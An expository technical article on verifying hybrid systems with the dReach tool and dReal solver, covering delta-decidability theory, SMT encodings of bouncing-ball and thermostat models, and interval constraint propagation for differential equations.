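# Delta-reachability of hybrid systems with dReach and its extension to neural network controllers

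## Hybrid systems and the two answers of delta-reachability

dReach is a software tool that checks the safety of hybrid systems, that is, systems in which continuous motion and discrete switches act together. An engine whose fuel injection a microprocessor regulates is one example; a ball that falls and rebounds is another. The user supplies a model, a description of the states that count as unsafe, limits on time and on the number of switches, and a small positive number, delta (δ). dReach then returns one of two answers. "Safe" means that the model cannot reach an unsafe state within the limits. "Delta-unsafe" means that a version of the model loosened by δ can reach a correspondingly loosened unsafe set. Soonho Kong, Sicun Gao, Wei Chen and Edmund Clarke of Carnegie Mellon University described the tool in *dReach* (2015). It rests on a theory that Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Clarke had published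 three years earlier.

### The hybrid automaton

The usual mathematical model of such a system is the hybrid automaton. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) introduces it with a thermostat that has two modes, Off and On, and a real variable x for the temperature. Each mode has a flow, a differential equation that governs x in that mode. The flow is dx/dt = −0.1x in Off, so the room cools, and dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x in On, so it warms. Each mode also has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton is in that mode. The invariant is x ≥ 18 in Off and x ≤ 22 in On. The automaton switches modes by jumps. Each jump has a guard, which determines when the switch may happen, and a reset, which sets the variables' values afterwards. The heater may turn on once x < 19 and off once x > 21, and the reset leaves the temperature unchanged. The automaton starts in Off with x = 20.

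The automaton may switch modes when a guard is true and must switch before the invariant becomes false. The temperature falls from 20 degrees to 19 after about 0.51 time units and to 18 after about 1.05, and the heater may come on at any moment in between. The automaton therefore has infinitely many trajectories, and a simulation follows only one at a time.

The reachability problem is to decide whether any trajectory from an initial state reaches a given set of states, where a state is a mode together with a value for each variable. If the set contains all the states an engineer wants to avoid, the answer "no" means that every trajectory avoids them. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) considers only trajectories that make at most k jumps, spend at most M time units in each mode, and keep the variables within a bounded region.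 A trajectory with k jumps has k + 1 stretches of flow, so it lasts at most (k + 1)M time units.

For the thermostat, k = 3 covers the sequence Off, On, Off, On. A limit of M = 3 excludes no runs, because the longest possible stay in a mode, cooling from 22 degrees to 18, takes about 2.01 time units. The limit on jumps does exclude runs with more than three jumps, so a negative answer for k = 3 does not apply to them.

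### Why exact answers are out of reach

No algorithm solves the unbounded problem, even for automata simpler than the thermostat. Henzinger states the result for automata in which each variable changes at a constant rate within a mode, though the rate can differ between modes. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple computers that can raise or lower two counters by one and test them for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can tell in general whether they halt. A hybrid automaton can store the two counters in its continuous variables and enter a chosen mode exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide whether the machine halts.

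Limiting time alone does not always make reachability decidable, because jumps take no time and any number of them can fit into a short interval. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) studies rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate lies in a given interval. It shows that time-bounded reachability is decidable for them if no rate is negative, but undecidable if variables can both rise and fall, because a full run of a two-counter machine then fits into bounded time. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the decidable case is NEXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time.

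dReach limits the number of jumps too. Both the theory paper of 2014 and the tool paper of 2015 describe bounded reachability as undecidable even for simple hybrid systems, and this needs a qualification. The classical theorems, as Henzinger gives them, set no limit on the number of jumps. For linear hybrid automata, whose conditions are linear inequalities and whose rates do not depend on the variables, he also shows that one can compute exactly which states a single flow or jump leads to. Once k is fixed, a finite chain of such computations settles the question.

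Even with both limits, the functions in the model remain a difficulty. Realistic models contain sines, exponentials and solutions of nonlinear differential equations, and a computer can only approximate their values. If safety depends on whether some quantity is greater than zero, and the quantity is 0.001, a good enough approximation will show that it is positive. But if the quantity is exactly zero, no approximation can rule out a smaller positive value, so the computer can keep refining its approximation forever without settling the question.

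Exact ties of this kind seldom matter to an engineer. Martin Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) accordingly gives a safety procedure for linear and polynomial hybrid systems that can fail only on pathological cases of no practical interest. But allowing imprecision helps only if it enters in the right place. Henzinger mentions a theory that replaces single trajectories with bundles of almost identical ones, and reports that its results hardly differ from the ordinary ones.

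### Loosening formulas and automata

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, build δ into the formulas. One can rewrite any formula so that its basic parts have the form t > 0 or t ≥ 0, where t is a term such as x − 18. The delta-weakening of the formula replaces t > 0 with t > −δ and t ≥ 0 with t ≥ −δ. An equation t = 0 becomes |t| ≤ δ. The ranges of the variables stay the same. Any values that satisfy the original formula also satisfy the weakened one, but the converse can fail.

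Weakening a hybrid automaton means weakening all the formulas for its initial conditions, flows, invariants and jumps. With δ = 0.01, the thermostat may start anywhere between 19.99 and 20.01 degrees, the invariant of Off becomes x ≥ 17.99, and the heater may come on below 19.01. A jump may shift the temperature by up to 0.01. The flow formula relates the temperature on entering a mode to the temperature t time units later, and after weakening, the later value may be off by up to 0.01. These errors do not grow while the system stays in one mode, but they can add up over several jumps.

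Delta has no physical unit, and its effect depends on how the modeller writes the condition. The invariant 1000(x − 18) ≥ 0 describes the same thermostat, but with δ = 0.01 its weakened form lets x fall only 0.00001 degrees below 18. Gao and colleagues stressed in 2014 that the perturbation is syntactic, meaning that it changes the description of the system. Weakening the formulas can add trajectories but never removes any, because a trajectory of the original automaton satisfies every original formula and therefore every weakened one.

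### The two answers and where they overlap

The delta-reachability problem for given k and M asks for one of two statements:

- Safe: the automaton cannot reach the unsafe set within the bounds.
- Delta-unsafe: the weakened automaton can reach the weakened unsafe set within the bounds.

At least one of them is always true. Sometimes both are, and then the algorithm may return either.

For the thermostat, again with δ = 0.01, the correct answer depends on the unsafe threshold. If temperatures of 17 or less count as unsafe, only "safe" is correct, because even the weakened automaton stays above 17.9. If the threshold is 18.5, only "delta-unsafe" is correct, because the original automaton can reach it. If the threshold is 17.99, both answers are correct. The original automaton never cools below 18, but the weakened unsafe set extends up to 18, which the weakened automaton reaches. With δ = 0.001,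 only "safe" is correct for this threshold.

For some safe systems, "delta-unsafe" is a correct answer however small the user makes delta. If the unsafe set consists of all temperatures strictly below 18, for example, the thermostat never enters it but can reach exactly 18. The weakened set x < 18 + δ contains 18 for every positive δ.

A "safe" answer means that the original model, without any delta perturbation, cannot reach the unsafe set. If it can, the algorithm must return "delta-unsafe". But a "delta-unsafe" answer does not imply that the original model can reach the unsafe set, as the threshold of 17.99 shows. Kong and colleagues recommend treating a delta-unsafe system as unsafe when delta is very small, though this recommendation is open to dispute.

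Gao and colleagues call a formula delta-robust if weakening it by delta does not change its truth value. For robust formulas the two answers do not overlap, so the answer is exact. However, a user cannot always check robustness beforehand, because it is undecidable for any class of formulas whose exact truth is undecidable.

### The decidability theorem

The theorem of 2014 states that, for any positive rational δ and any k and M, an algorithm exists that always stops and returns a correct answer. It holds under four conditions:

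- The variables range over a bounded region.
- The functions in the model are computable, which means that a program can approximate their values to any precision from good enough approximations of their arguments. Polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions all qualify.
- Each flow describes continuous trajectories.
- If a flow allows several values at the same moment, either all of them satisfy the invariant or none does.

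Solutions of differential equations count as computable if the right-hand side is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that for some constant c, its values at any two points differ by at most c times the distance between the points. Both modes of the thermostat satisfy this condition with c = 0.1.

The proof reduces a logical question to estimating one number. Bounded reachability is a formula asserting that suitable starting values, end values and durations exist. The proof replaces each basic condition t ≥ 0 or t > 0 in this formula with the term t itself. It replaces "and" with a minimum, "or" with a maximum, "there exists" with a maximum over the variable's range, and "for all" with a minimum over that range. The result is the number α. If α is below zero, the formula is false; if α is above −δ, the weakened formula is true. Boundedness matters because the maximum or minimum of a computable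 function over a bounded closed range is also computable.

The algorithm approximates α with an error below δ/4 and compares the result with −δ/2. A result of −δ/2 or more guarantees that α exceeds −3δ/4, and so the weakened formula is true. A smaller result guarantees that α is less than −δ/4, and so the original formula is false. At no point does the algorithm have to recognise an exact tie. (In the 2012 paper Gao, Avigad and Clarke carry out the argument for a strengthened formula and obtain this version by negation.)

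For example, the formula "some x between −1 and 1 satisfies x² + 0.001 ≤ 0" is false, and its α is −0.001. With δ = 0.01, the algorithm reports that the weakened formula is true, since x = 0 satisfies it. With δ = 0.0001, it reports that the original formula is false.

The 2012 paper states that the general problem remains undecidable if one drops either the bounds on the variables or delta. It also contrasts its own result with a method for equations by Stefan Ratschan and co-workers, which may run forever on formulas that are not robust.

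### What the answers cost

Although an algorithm exists for the problem, it may be slow. Gao and colleagues measure the problem's difficulty without counting the work of computing the functions in the model, as if a subroutine supplied their values. Measured this way, the problem without invariants is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here, a proposed solution is a sequence of modes with durations and values. Invariants raise the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the formula then has to express that a trajectory exists for which the invariant holds at every moment of each stay in a mode. For linear and polynomial automata, the problem therefore ranges from NP-complete to complete for the second level.

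The problem is PSPACE-complete when the right-hand sides of the differential equations can be computed in polynomial time, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most of the difficulty comes from the equations, because solving even one Lipschitz-continuous differential equation to a given precision can be PSPACE-complete. Searching over modes and jumps does not raise the complexity class.

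Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) prove decidability in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* by evaluating the formula on a grid fine enough that every function changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point. With ten variables between 0 and 1 and a spacing of 0.001, the grid has about 10³⁰ points. A smaller delta requires a finer grid, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the input. A practical solver therefore has to discard large regions without evaluating the formula at their grid points.

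### From the theory to dReal and dReach

The same paper also set a standard for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula containing arithmetic true. Gao, Avigad and Clarke call an SMT solver delta-complete if it always returns either "unsat", meaning that the formula has no solution, or "delta-sat", meaning that its weakening has one. Some earlier solvers had used numerical methods, but without a general account of what their answers guarantee. In *SAT Modulo ODE*, for instance, Eggers, Fränzle and Herde (2008) built safe numerical enclosures of the solutions of differential equations into a solver for large Boolean combinations of nonlinear constraints.

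Gao, Kong and Clarke presented the solver dReal in 2013. In *SAT Modulo ODEs*, from the same year, they extended it to differential equations and to conditions that must hold throughout an interval of time, and tested it on formulas with several hundred equations and variables. dReach applies dReal to hybrid systems by translating the automaton, the unsafe set and the bounds into formulas for it to solve. If dReal returns "unsat" for every number of jumps up to k, the system is safe within the bounds. If it returns "delta-sat" for any of them, the system is delta-unsafe, and the answer comes with a witness, a small box of values with its trajectory. dReal's project page calls this "bounded δ-complete reachability analysis".

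The theorem is relevant to verifying neural controllers because it covers sums, products, quotients and exponentials, and a network with smooth units such as the sigmoid is a composition of these. In 2014, Gao, Kong and colleagues tried dReach on a heart-cell model that already had a sigmoid in its differential equations.

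## Writing a hybrid system as a formula

dReach reads a hybrid automaton from a text file in a format called drh and translates it into formulas for dReal. The user never has to write these formulas, but their structure determines which models dReach can handle and how quickly a problem grows with the number of jumps. To introduce the format, Kong and colleagues use a ball that falls through air and rebounds from the floor with some loss of speed.

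### The model file

A drh file consists of macros, variable declarations, modes, an initial condition and a goal. Macros name constants, and dReach substitutes their values before it processes the rest of the file. The ball's file defines a drag coefficient D = 0.45 and a coefficient of restitution K = 0.9, which is the fraction of its speed the ball keeps when it bounces.

Each variable has a declared domain. The height x ranges from 0 to 15 and the velocity v, which is positive upward, from −18 to 18. The gravitational acceleration g has the single value 9.8. The special variable time ranges from 0 to 3 and limits the length of each stay in a mode, so its upper end is the bound M. Together the domains form the bounded region that the decidability theorem requires, and trajectories that leave it are excluded.

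The ball has one mode for falling and one for rising:

| | Mode 1: falling | Mode 2: rising |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | v ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 | v ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0 |
| Flow | dx/dt = v, dv/dt = −g + Dv² | dx/dt = v, dv/dt = −g − Dv² |
| Guard | x = 0 | v = 0 |
| Next mode | 2 | 1 |
| Reset | x′ = x, v′ = −Kv | x′ = x, v′ = v |

In the file, the rebound is written `(x = 0) ==> @2 (and (x' = x) (v' = - K * v))`. The guard comes before the arrow, `@2` is the next mode, and the rest is the reset, where a prime marks the value after the jump. As with the thermostat, the guard only permits the jump. The invariant forces it, because a falling ball that stayed in mode 1 at x = 0 would reach a negative height.

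The ball starts in mode 1 at a height of at least 5 with zero velocity. The goal is the set of states that dReach checks for reachability, here mode 1 with x ≥ 0.45. In a safety analysis, the goal is the unsafe set, so the analyst enters the negation of the requirement. For example, if a water level must stay between two limits, the goal is a level below the lower limit or above the upper one.

The flows in the table correct a sign error in the published file. Drag opposes motion, so it should push a falling ball upward and a rising ball downward. Kong and colleagues print both drag terms with their signs reversed, so the air pushes the ball in the direction it is already moving. With the printed signs, a ball dropped from a height of 5 or more would exceed the velocity limit of 18 after falling about 3.1 units, so no trajectory could reach the floor. With the corrected signs, its speed stays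 below about 4.7, the value at which drag balances gravity.

dReal's project page has a version of the file with the right signs, D = 0.1 and K = 0.95, but the formula that the page lists as its translation has drag proportional to v instead of v², with coefficients 0.45 and 0.9. dReal cannot detect such mistakes, because a formula with a wrong sign is still well-formed. A "safe" answer therefore applies to the file as written and may not hold for the system the modeller intended.

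### The formula for k jumps

For each number of jumps k, dReach has to express that a trajectory with exactly k jumps ends in the goal. Its flows are numbered from 0 to k. Flow i has a start state sᵢ, an end state eᵢ and a duration tᵢ, and all of these are unknowns for which the solver seeks values within their domains. For an automaton without invariants, Gao and colleagues in their 2014 preprint join three kinds of constraint with "and" (∧):

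- Start: for some mode q, init_q(s₀) ∧ flow_q(s₀, e₀, t₀) ∧ enforce(q, 0).
- Each jump, for i from 0 to k − 1: for some modes q and q′, jump_qq′(eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) ∧ flow_q′(sᵢ₊₁, eᵢ₊₁, tᵢ₊₁) ∧ enforce(q, q′, i) ∧ enforce(q′, i + 1).
- End: for some mode q, unsafe_q(e_k) ∧ enforce(q, k).

The constraint flow_q(s, e, t) holds if the differential equations of mode q lead from s to e in time t. The constraint jump_qq′ combines the guard, which applies to the end of one flow, with the reset, which determines the start of the next. "For some mode" stands for an "or" with one alternative per mode.

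The formula checks for unsafe states only at the end of the last flow. This is sufficient because the duration of that flow is not fixed, so if a trajectory passes through an unsafe state earlier, a shorter trajectory ends there.

The enforce conditions link choices that would otherwise be independent. Without them, the solver could choose the rebound from mode 1 to mode 2 for both the first and second jumps, even though the ball is in mode 2 after the first. Gao and colleagues introduce a Boolean variable b(q, i) for every mode q and step i, which is true if the automaton is in mode q during flow i. The condition enforce(q, i) makes b(q, i) true and the variables of all other modes at step i false. The version with two modes, enforce(q, q′, i), is meant to do this for q at step i and for q′ at step i + 1.

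The preprint's definition of enforce(q, q′, i) contains a misprint. It includes "not b(q′, i + 1)", which contradicts the condition enforce(q′, i + 1) that follows it in the formula. The intended condition is b(q′, i + 1). As printed, the formula has no solution for any k of 1 or more, so every automaton would appear safe for those values of k.

The preprint's formula for automata without invariants also omits the final enforce condition, which its formula for automata with invariants includes. In the ball example, the goal concerns mode 1, but after one jump the ball is rising in mode 2. Without the condition, a ball that passes a height of 0.5 on its way up would count as having reached the goal.

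*SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal* (Bae, Kong and Gao, 2015) replaces the Boolean variables with one numeric variable per step, whose value is the number of the current mode. Because the variable has only one value at each step, this encoding needs no separate conditions to exclude the other modes.

### Differential equations as constraints

SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, has no notation for differential equations, so dReal extends it. The command `define-ode` gives a name, such as `flow_1`, to a group of equations. The term `(integral 0. time_0 [x_0_0 v_0_0] flow_1)` stands for the values that x and v reach if they start from `x_0_0` and `v_0_0` and follow `flow_1` for `time_0` time units. An equation sets the end-of-flow variables equal to these values. For the falling ball, the final height is the initial height plus the integral of v over that time, and the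 final velocity is the initial velocity plus the integral of −g + Dv².

The modeller does not have to solve the equations. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) treats the solution as a function that may appear in a formula without an explicit expression, and dReal computes guaranteed numerical bounds on its values. The integral is a relation between a start, a duration and an end, and the file can leave any of them open. Giving the start and leaving the end open is the usual initial value problem. The ball's rebound constrains both ends and leaves the duration open, since the fall ends at height 0 and the solver must compute how long it takes. If the equations contain an unknown parameter and measurements fix the state at several times, the same kind of constraint can express fitting a model to data.

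### Invariants at every moment

Guards and goals concern single moments, but an invariant has to hold throughout a stay in a mode, so checking it only at the start and end is not enough. Suppose a modeller treats the whole flight between two rebounds as one mode, with the invariant x ≤ 0.5 to represent a low ceiling. A ball that leaves the floor at a speed of 4.18 rises to about 0.65 and falls back. Its height is 0 at both ends of the flight, so checking only the end points would accept a trajectory that the invariant forbids. Every "safe" answer would still be valid, because dropping a constraint only adds trajectories, but the check could produce false alarms.

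The formula therefore needs the quantifier "for all" over time, which dReal provides through the keyword `forall_t`. The condition `(forall_t 1 [0 time_0] (>= x_0_t 0))` requires the height to stay at or above zero at every moment from 0 to `time_0` along the flow of mode 1. Here `x_0_t` is the height at a given moment. In the resulting formulas, "there exists" comes first and covers the states and durations, and "for all" then covers the moments within those durations. This restricted pattern is easier to handle than arbitrary combinations of the two quantifiers.

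For the ball with the corrected signs, checking the invariants at the end points of each flow would be enough. A falling ball keeps falling until it reaches the floor, so if its height is not negative at the end, it was not negative earlier. A rising ball slows down steadily, so if its velocity is not negative at the end, it was not negative earlier, and its height never decreased. dReach still generates the `forall_t` conditions, and in the listing on the project page it also includes separate conditions for each invariant at the start and end of the flow.

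The effect of δ-weakening on the invariant condition depends on how the condition is written. Gao and colleagues (2014) wrote it as an implication, in which for every time t during the stay and every state z, if flow_q(sᵢ, z, t) holds, then z satisfies the invariant. In a 2013 paper, Gao and colleagues instead substituted the solution of the differential equations directly into the invariant. Without weakening, the two forms are equivalent as long as each start state has only one trajectory. The implication means that z is smaller than the solution, is greater than it, or satisfies the invariant. After weakening, at least one of the two comparisons holds for every z, so the implication imposes no condition at all. If the solution is substituted into the invariant, weakening only relaxes the invariant by δ, as intended.

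Nondeterministic flows, in which several trajectories can leave the same state, cause a further difficulty. A simple case is the two-mode automaton in *Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* (Nguyen, Haddad and Johnson, 2022). In its first mode, x starts at 0, grows at any rate between 1 and 2, and must not exceed 5. After three time units, x can be anywhere from 3 to 6. The automaton can stay in the mode this long because x stays within the limit on at least one trajectory. But the implication requires every state the flow allows to satisfy the invariant, so it rules out even the trajectories that stay within the limit. A formula that leaves out real trajectories can lead to a false "safe" result, which is much worse than a false alarm.

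The correct condition would be that some trajectory satisfies the invariant at all times. This condition quantifies over functions of time, whereas dReal's formulas quantify only over numbers. Gao and colleagues conjectured in 2014 that such conditions cannot in general be translated into the simpler kind of formula. Their theorem therefore requires that, at each moment, either all the values a flow allows satisfy the invariant or none do. They call such invariants "strictly imposed". Deterministic flows always meet this requirement.

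Nguyen's automaton does not meet this condition, but its dynamics are simple enough that Nguyen and colleagues need to check the invariant only at the end points. If x gets from one value to another at rates between 1 and 2, its average rate also lies between 1 and 2, so it could have made the same move at that constant rate. The straight path between two permitted values stays within the invariant if the invariant is an interval or, more generally, a convex set. The argument depends on convex invariants and on rates that do not vary with the state, so it does not extend to general nonlinear flows.

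### The ball with two jumps

For k = 2 the ball falls, rises and falls again. Let xᵢ and vᵢ be its height and velocity at the start of flow i, xᵢᵗ and vᵢᵗ their values at the end, tᵢ the duration and mᵢ the mode. Besides the domains, the formula consists of the following constraints, all joined by "and":

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Start | m₀ = 1, x₀ ≥ 5, v₀ = 0 |
| First fall | flow 1 leads from (x₀, v₀) to (x₀ᵗ, v₀ᵗ) in time t₀, with v ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 throughout |
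| Rebound | x₀ᵗ = 0, m₁ = 2, x₁ = x₀ᵗ, v₁ = −0.9v₀ᵗ |
| Rise | flow 2 leads from (x₁, v₁) to (x₁ᵗ, v₁ᵗ) in time t₁, with v ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0 throughout |
| Highest point | v₁ᵗ = 0, m₂ = 1, x₂ = x₁ᵗ, v₂ = v₁ᵗ |
| Second fall | flow 1 leads from (x₂, v₂) to (x₂ᵗ, v₂ᵗ) in time t₂, with v ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 throughout |
| Goal | m₂ = 1, x₂ᵗ ≥ 0.45 |

Each flow has six variables (two heights, two velocities, a duration and a mode), so the formula for two jumps has 18. A formula for k jumps of the ball has 6(k + 1) variables and 2(k + 1) differential equations. The variable count matches the experiments of Gao and colleagues, whose formulas for 10, 20 and 40 jumps have 66, 126 and 246 variables. If the formula for two jumps used one Boolean variable per mode and step instead of the numeric mode, it would have 15 real and six Boolean variables.

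The formula has a solution in which a ball dropped from a height of 5 lands after about 1.40 time units with a velocity of −4.64 and rebounds at 4.18. Its velocity reaches zero at a height of 0.65 after another 0.35 time units. The last flow may have duration zero, so the ball has then reached the goal of being in mode 1 above 0.45.

### Formula size and search

Each additional jump adds one flow and one group of jump constraints, so the length of the formula grows linearly with k, but the number of mode sequences can grow exponentially. The ball has only one sequence for each k, because falling and rising alternate. Bae and colleagues describe a water tank whose controller checks the level once per period and then sets the pump to on or off. This gives 2ᵏ mode sequences from a given first mode, or more than a million for k = 20. The constraints on the water level make many of them impossible,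 but the solver has to prove this.

One can leave the choice of modes to the solver or make it beforehand. *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal* (Zufferey, 2016) gives a single formula for a ball without drag that covers all mode sequences by joining the alternatives at each step with "or". In such a formula, each invariant should apply only when the automaton is in the corresponding mode. Zufferey instead joins the `forall_t` conditions for falling and rising with "and" and does not make either depend on the current mode. By the definition of `forall_t` that Bae and colleagues give, both conditions would then apply at every step, and the velocity at the start of each flow would have to be zero.

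dReach makes the choice beforehand. The listing on dReal's project page, for ten jumps, already fixes the modes as 1, 2, 1 and so on, and it contains only the flow and invariant of the mode at each step. The table above has the same structure. According to Bryce, Bogomolov and colleagues (2016), in *Instrumenting an SMT Solver to Solve Hybrid Network Reachability Problems*, dReach creates a separate formula for each mode sequence. This avoids sequences that the jumps do not permit, but it has a cost. When an SMT solver finds that some choices are incompatible, it records a conflict clause, a new constraint that prevents it from trying the same combination again. With separate formulas, what the solver learns from one sequence does not help with the next, even if the two differ only in their last mode.

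The single formula keeps these clauses, but dReal does not use the automaton's structure to guide its search. It may choose a first and a last mode that no series of jumps connects, then assign values to other variables before it has to backtrack. Bryce and colleagues therefore wrote HNSolve, an algorithm that first searches for mode sequences while ignoring the continuous variables. It then directs dReal along the sequences it finds and turns dead ends into conflict clauses. They report that the conflict clauses were critical for handling longer sequences.

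Formula size becomes a problem when several automata run in parallel. Combining them into a single automaton creates a mode for every combination of component modes. If component j has nⱼ modes, the standard formula grows with k times the product of all the nⱼ. Jump conditions are easy to write separately for each component, but flows are harder because the variables of all the components change simultaneously and may affect one another. In the example of Bae and colleagues, water runs from one tank into the next, so the level of the second depends on that of the first. The `integral` term accepts only a complete system of equations, so the formula needs one for every combination of pump settings.

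Bae and colleagues introduced two further commands to avoid this. The command `pintegral` describes a flow with placeholders for groups of equations, and `connect` fills each placeholder according to the mode of one component. Two tanks with a shared timer need five groups, one for the timer and two for each tank (pump on and pump off). Ten tanks would need 21 groups instead of 1,024 complete systems. The size of the formula grows with k times the sum of the nⱼ. On the two tanks with a bound of 3, dReal took 8 seconds with this encoding and 22,688 seconds, more than six hours, with the standard one. This was a single example, and neither run used additional search heuristics. In 2015 `forall_t` did not yet work with `pintegral`, and dReach itself accepted only single automata.

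Nguyen and colleagues shorten the formula in another way. The usual encoding contains k copies of the constraints that connect one state to the next. Theirs contains one copy and a "for all" over the step number, so that the same constraints have to connect every state to its successor. They implemented this for rectangular automata with the SMT solver Z3 and compared it with dReach and with HyComp, another bounded checker, on their two-mode automaton. All three tools correctly found the unsafe states unreachable, but their costs differed widely:

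| Tool | Time, k up to 32 | Time, k up to 64 | Time, k up to 128 | Memory, k up to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified encoding with Z3 | 0.81 s | 3.22 s | 5.36 s | 41 MB |
| HyComp | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 1.62 s | 129 MB |
| dReach | 82.6 s | 1,128 s | 19,896 s | 813 MB |

The comparison does not favour dReach, because the automaton needs only linear arithmetic, for which the other two tools use specialised methods. Nguyen's encoding also counts a flow and a jump as separate steps, while dReach counts only jumps, so the same k may not mean the same depth. dReach's times rise by a factor of 14 the first time k doubles and 18 the second. The number of mode sequences cannot explain this increase, because this automaton, like the ball, has only one for each k.

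Part of it comes from solving a separate, longer formula for each number of jumps. The rest must come from the work of solving each formula, since every additional jump adds continuous variables. dReal searches for their values by dividing their domains into boxes. Zufferey points out that one suitable small box is enough to establish delta-sat when a formula has a solution, but when it has none, the solver has to show that every box is empty, and there may be exponentially many.

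## How the solver reasons about differential equations

dReal searches for a solution by working with boxes, that is, products of intervals, one for each variable. It starts with the full domains and discards parts that cannot contain a solution. For ordinary arithmetic constraints this technique is well established. Flows are harder, because the solver usually has no explicit expression for the solutions of a differential equation.

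### Three components

dReal combines three existing packages. A SAT solver, built on opensmt, handles the logical structure of the formula. Interval constraint propagation (ICP), for which dReal uses realpaver, shrinks and splits boxes. CAPD, a library for validated numerical integration, encloses the solutions of differential equations. Bae and colleagues still listed the same three packages in 2015.

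The SAT solver works on a skeleton of the formula in which a Boolean variable stands for each basic constraint. In the procedure Gao and colleagues described in 2012, the solver looks for truth values that make the skeleton true. For a water tank, one such choice might be "pump on in the first period, off in the second". The solver then passes the chosen constraints to ICP, which checks them together. If ICP finds a suitable small box, the answer is "delta-sat". If it finds that the constraints have no common solution, the SAT solver tries another choice. The answer is "unsat" only when no choices remain.

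In dReach, SAT solvers reason about the mode changes and numerical methods handle the nonlinear dynamics, a combination that Kong and colleagues count among the tool's strengths. The general formula that Gao and colleagues gave in 2014 does not specify the modes, so the SAT solver has to choose them. If a formula fixes the mode sequence, as the listing on dReal's project page does, the SAT solver has less to decide.

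ICP can treat every constraint as an equation f = 0. Gao and colleagues turn an inequality t ≥ 0 into the equation t − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from 0 to some number above the maximum of t.

### Branch and prune

To discard a box, the solver must rule out all its points at once. It can do this with an interval extension of a function f, which takes a box and returns an interval that contains every value of f on that box. If the interval does not contain zero, the box contains no solution of f = 0. For example, in the equation x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4], the left side lies between −15 and −2 when y is in [2, 4], so the solver can cut the interval for y down to [0, 2].

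ICP applies this test in a loop, which starts with the full domain on a stack of boxes:

1. Take a box from the stack. If the stack is empty, answer "unsat".
2. Prune the box with each constraint in turn until none of them shrinks it noticeably.
3. If nothing is left of the box, return to step 1.
4. If the interval extension of some constraint still has a width of δ or more on the box, split the box in two, put both halves on the stack and return to step 1.
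5. Otherwise answer "delta-sat" and return the box as the witness.

Pruning sometimes decides a problem without any splitting. In their conference slides, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) used the equations y = sin x and y = arctan x, which have no common solution when both variables are between 0.5 and 1. Since arctan x is at most 0.785 for these x, y is at most 0.785, and then y = sin x limits x to at most 0.903. Similarly, y ≥ 0.5 and y = arctan x require x to be at least 0.546. The new limits on x then tighten the limits on y, and the process repeats. After about five rounds, the lower limit on x exceeds the upper limit, so the box is empty.

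### Pruning with a flow

ICP can use a differential equation in the same way. Let X₀ be the current box for the start state, T the interval for the duration and Xₜ the box for the end state. The equation relates all three, so intervals for any two of them restrict the third. In *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, Gao and colleagues define one pruning operator for each case:

- Forward pruning encloses all states that trajectories from X₀ can reach at times in T, and intersects this enclosure with Xₜ.
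- Backward pruning does the same in reverse. It follows the equation with the opposite sign from Xₜ back over times in T, and intersects the result with X₀.
- Time pruning removes those parts of T during which the enclosure of the trajectories from X₀ does not meet Xₜ.

In each case the result is the smallest box around what remains. The solver repeats the three operations until the intervals stop changing.

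The equation dx/dt = −x is simple enough to check by hand, since a trajectory from x₀ reaches x₀e⁻ᵗ after time t. Suppose that the start lies in [1, 2], the duration in [0, 1] and the end in [0, 0.5]. One pass gives:

| After | Start | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial intervals | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| Forward pruning | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0.368, 0.5] |
| Time pruning | [1, 2] | [0.693, 1] | [0.368, 0.5] |
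| Backward pruning | [1, 1.359] | [0.693, 1] | [0.368, 0.5] |

The smallest possible end value is 1/e, about 0.368, because the lowest start value can decay for at most one time unit. Every trajectory stays above 0.5 until time ln 2, about 0.693. Following the equation backwards from 0.5 for one time unit gives 0.5e, about 1.359, so no higher start value can reach the end interval in time. The solver computes numerical enclosures rather than using the formula x₀e⁻ᵗ, so its intervals would be slightly wider.

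A second pass changes nothing, because each limit in the last row is attained by some solution. But most points in the box are not solutions. For example, a trajectory that starts at 1.359 and lasts 0.693 time units ends at 0.68, which is outside the end interval. So the solver has to split the box. If it halves the duration interval, for example, the lower half runs from 0.693 to about 0.847, and pruning then narrows the end to [0.429, 0.5] and the start to [1, 1.166].

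If the end interval had been [0, 0.3], forward pruning would have emptied it, because no trajectory falls below 0.368 in the time available. A single enclosure would have ruled out every combination of start value and duration.

The pseudo-code for these operators contains errors, both in the preprint and in the published version, *SAT Modulo ODEs*. The routines divide T into short slices and compute an enclosure for each. The time-pruning routine moves on to the next slice only if the current enclosure misses Xₜ, so once an enclosure intersects Xₜ, it tests the same slice forever. In the example, with slices 0.1 wide, it would get stuck on the slice from 0.6 to 0.7. The routine should move on in either case.

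The loop conditions of all three routines, read literally, also skip the last slice, which would be a more dangerous mistake in a program. Without the slice from 0.9 to 1, forward pruning would compute a smallest end value of 0.407 instead of 0.368. For an end interval of [0, 0.4], it would then find no solution, although a trajectory starting at 1 reaches 0.368. The operators' mathematical definitions do not have this fault. The published running times show that the program terminated, so it cannot have followed the printed time-pruning routine exactly.

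### Why "unsat" is reliable

Gao and colleagues call a pruning operator well-defined if it meets three conditions for every box B and every constraint f = 0:

- The pruned box lies inside B.
- If the pruned box is not empty, the interval extension of f on it contains zero.
- The pruned box contains every solution of f = 0 that lies in B.

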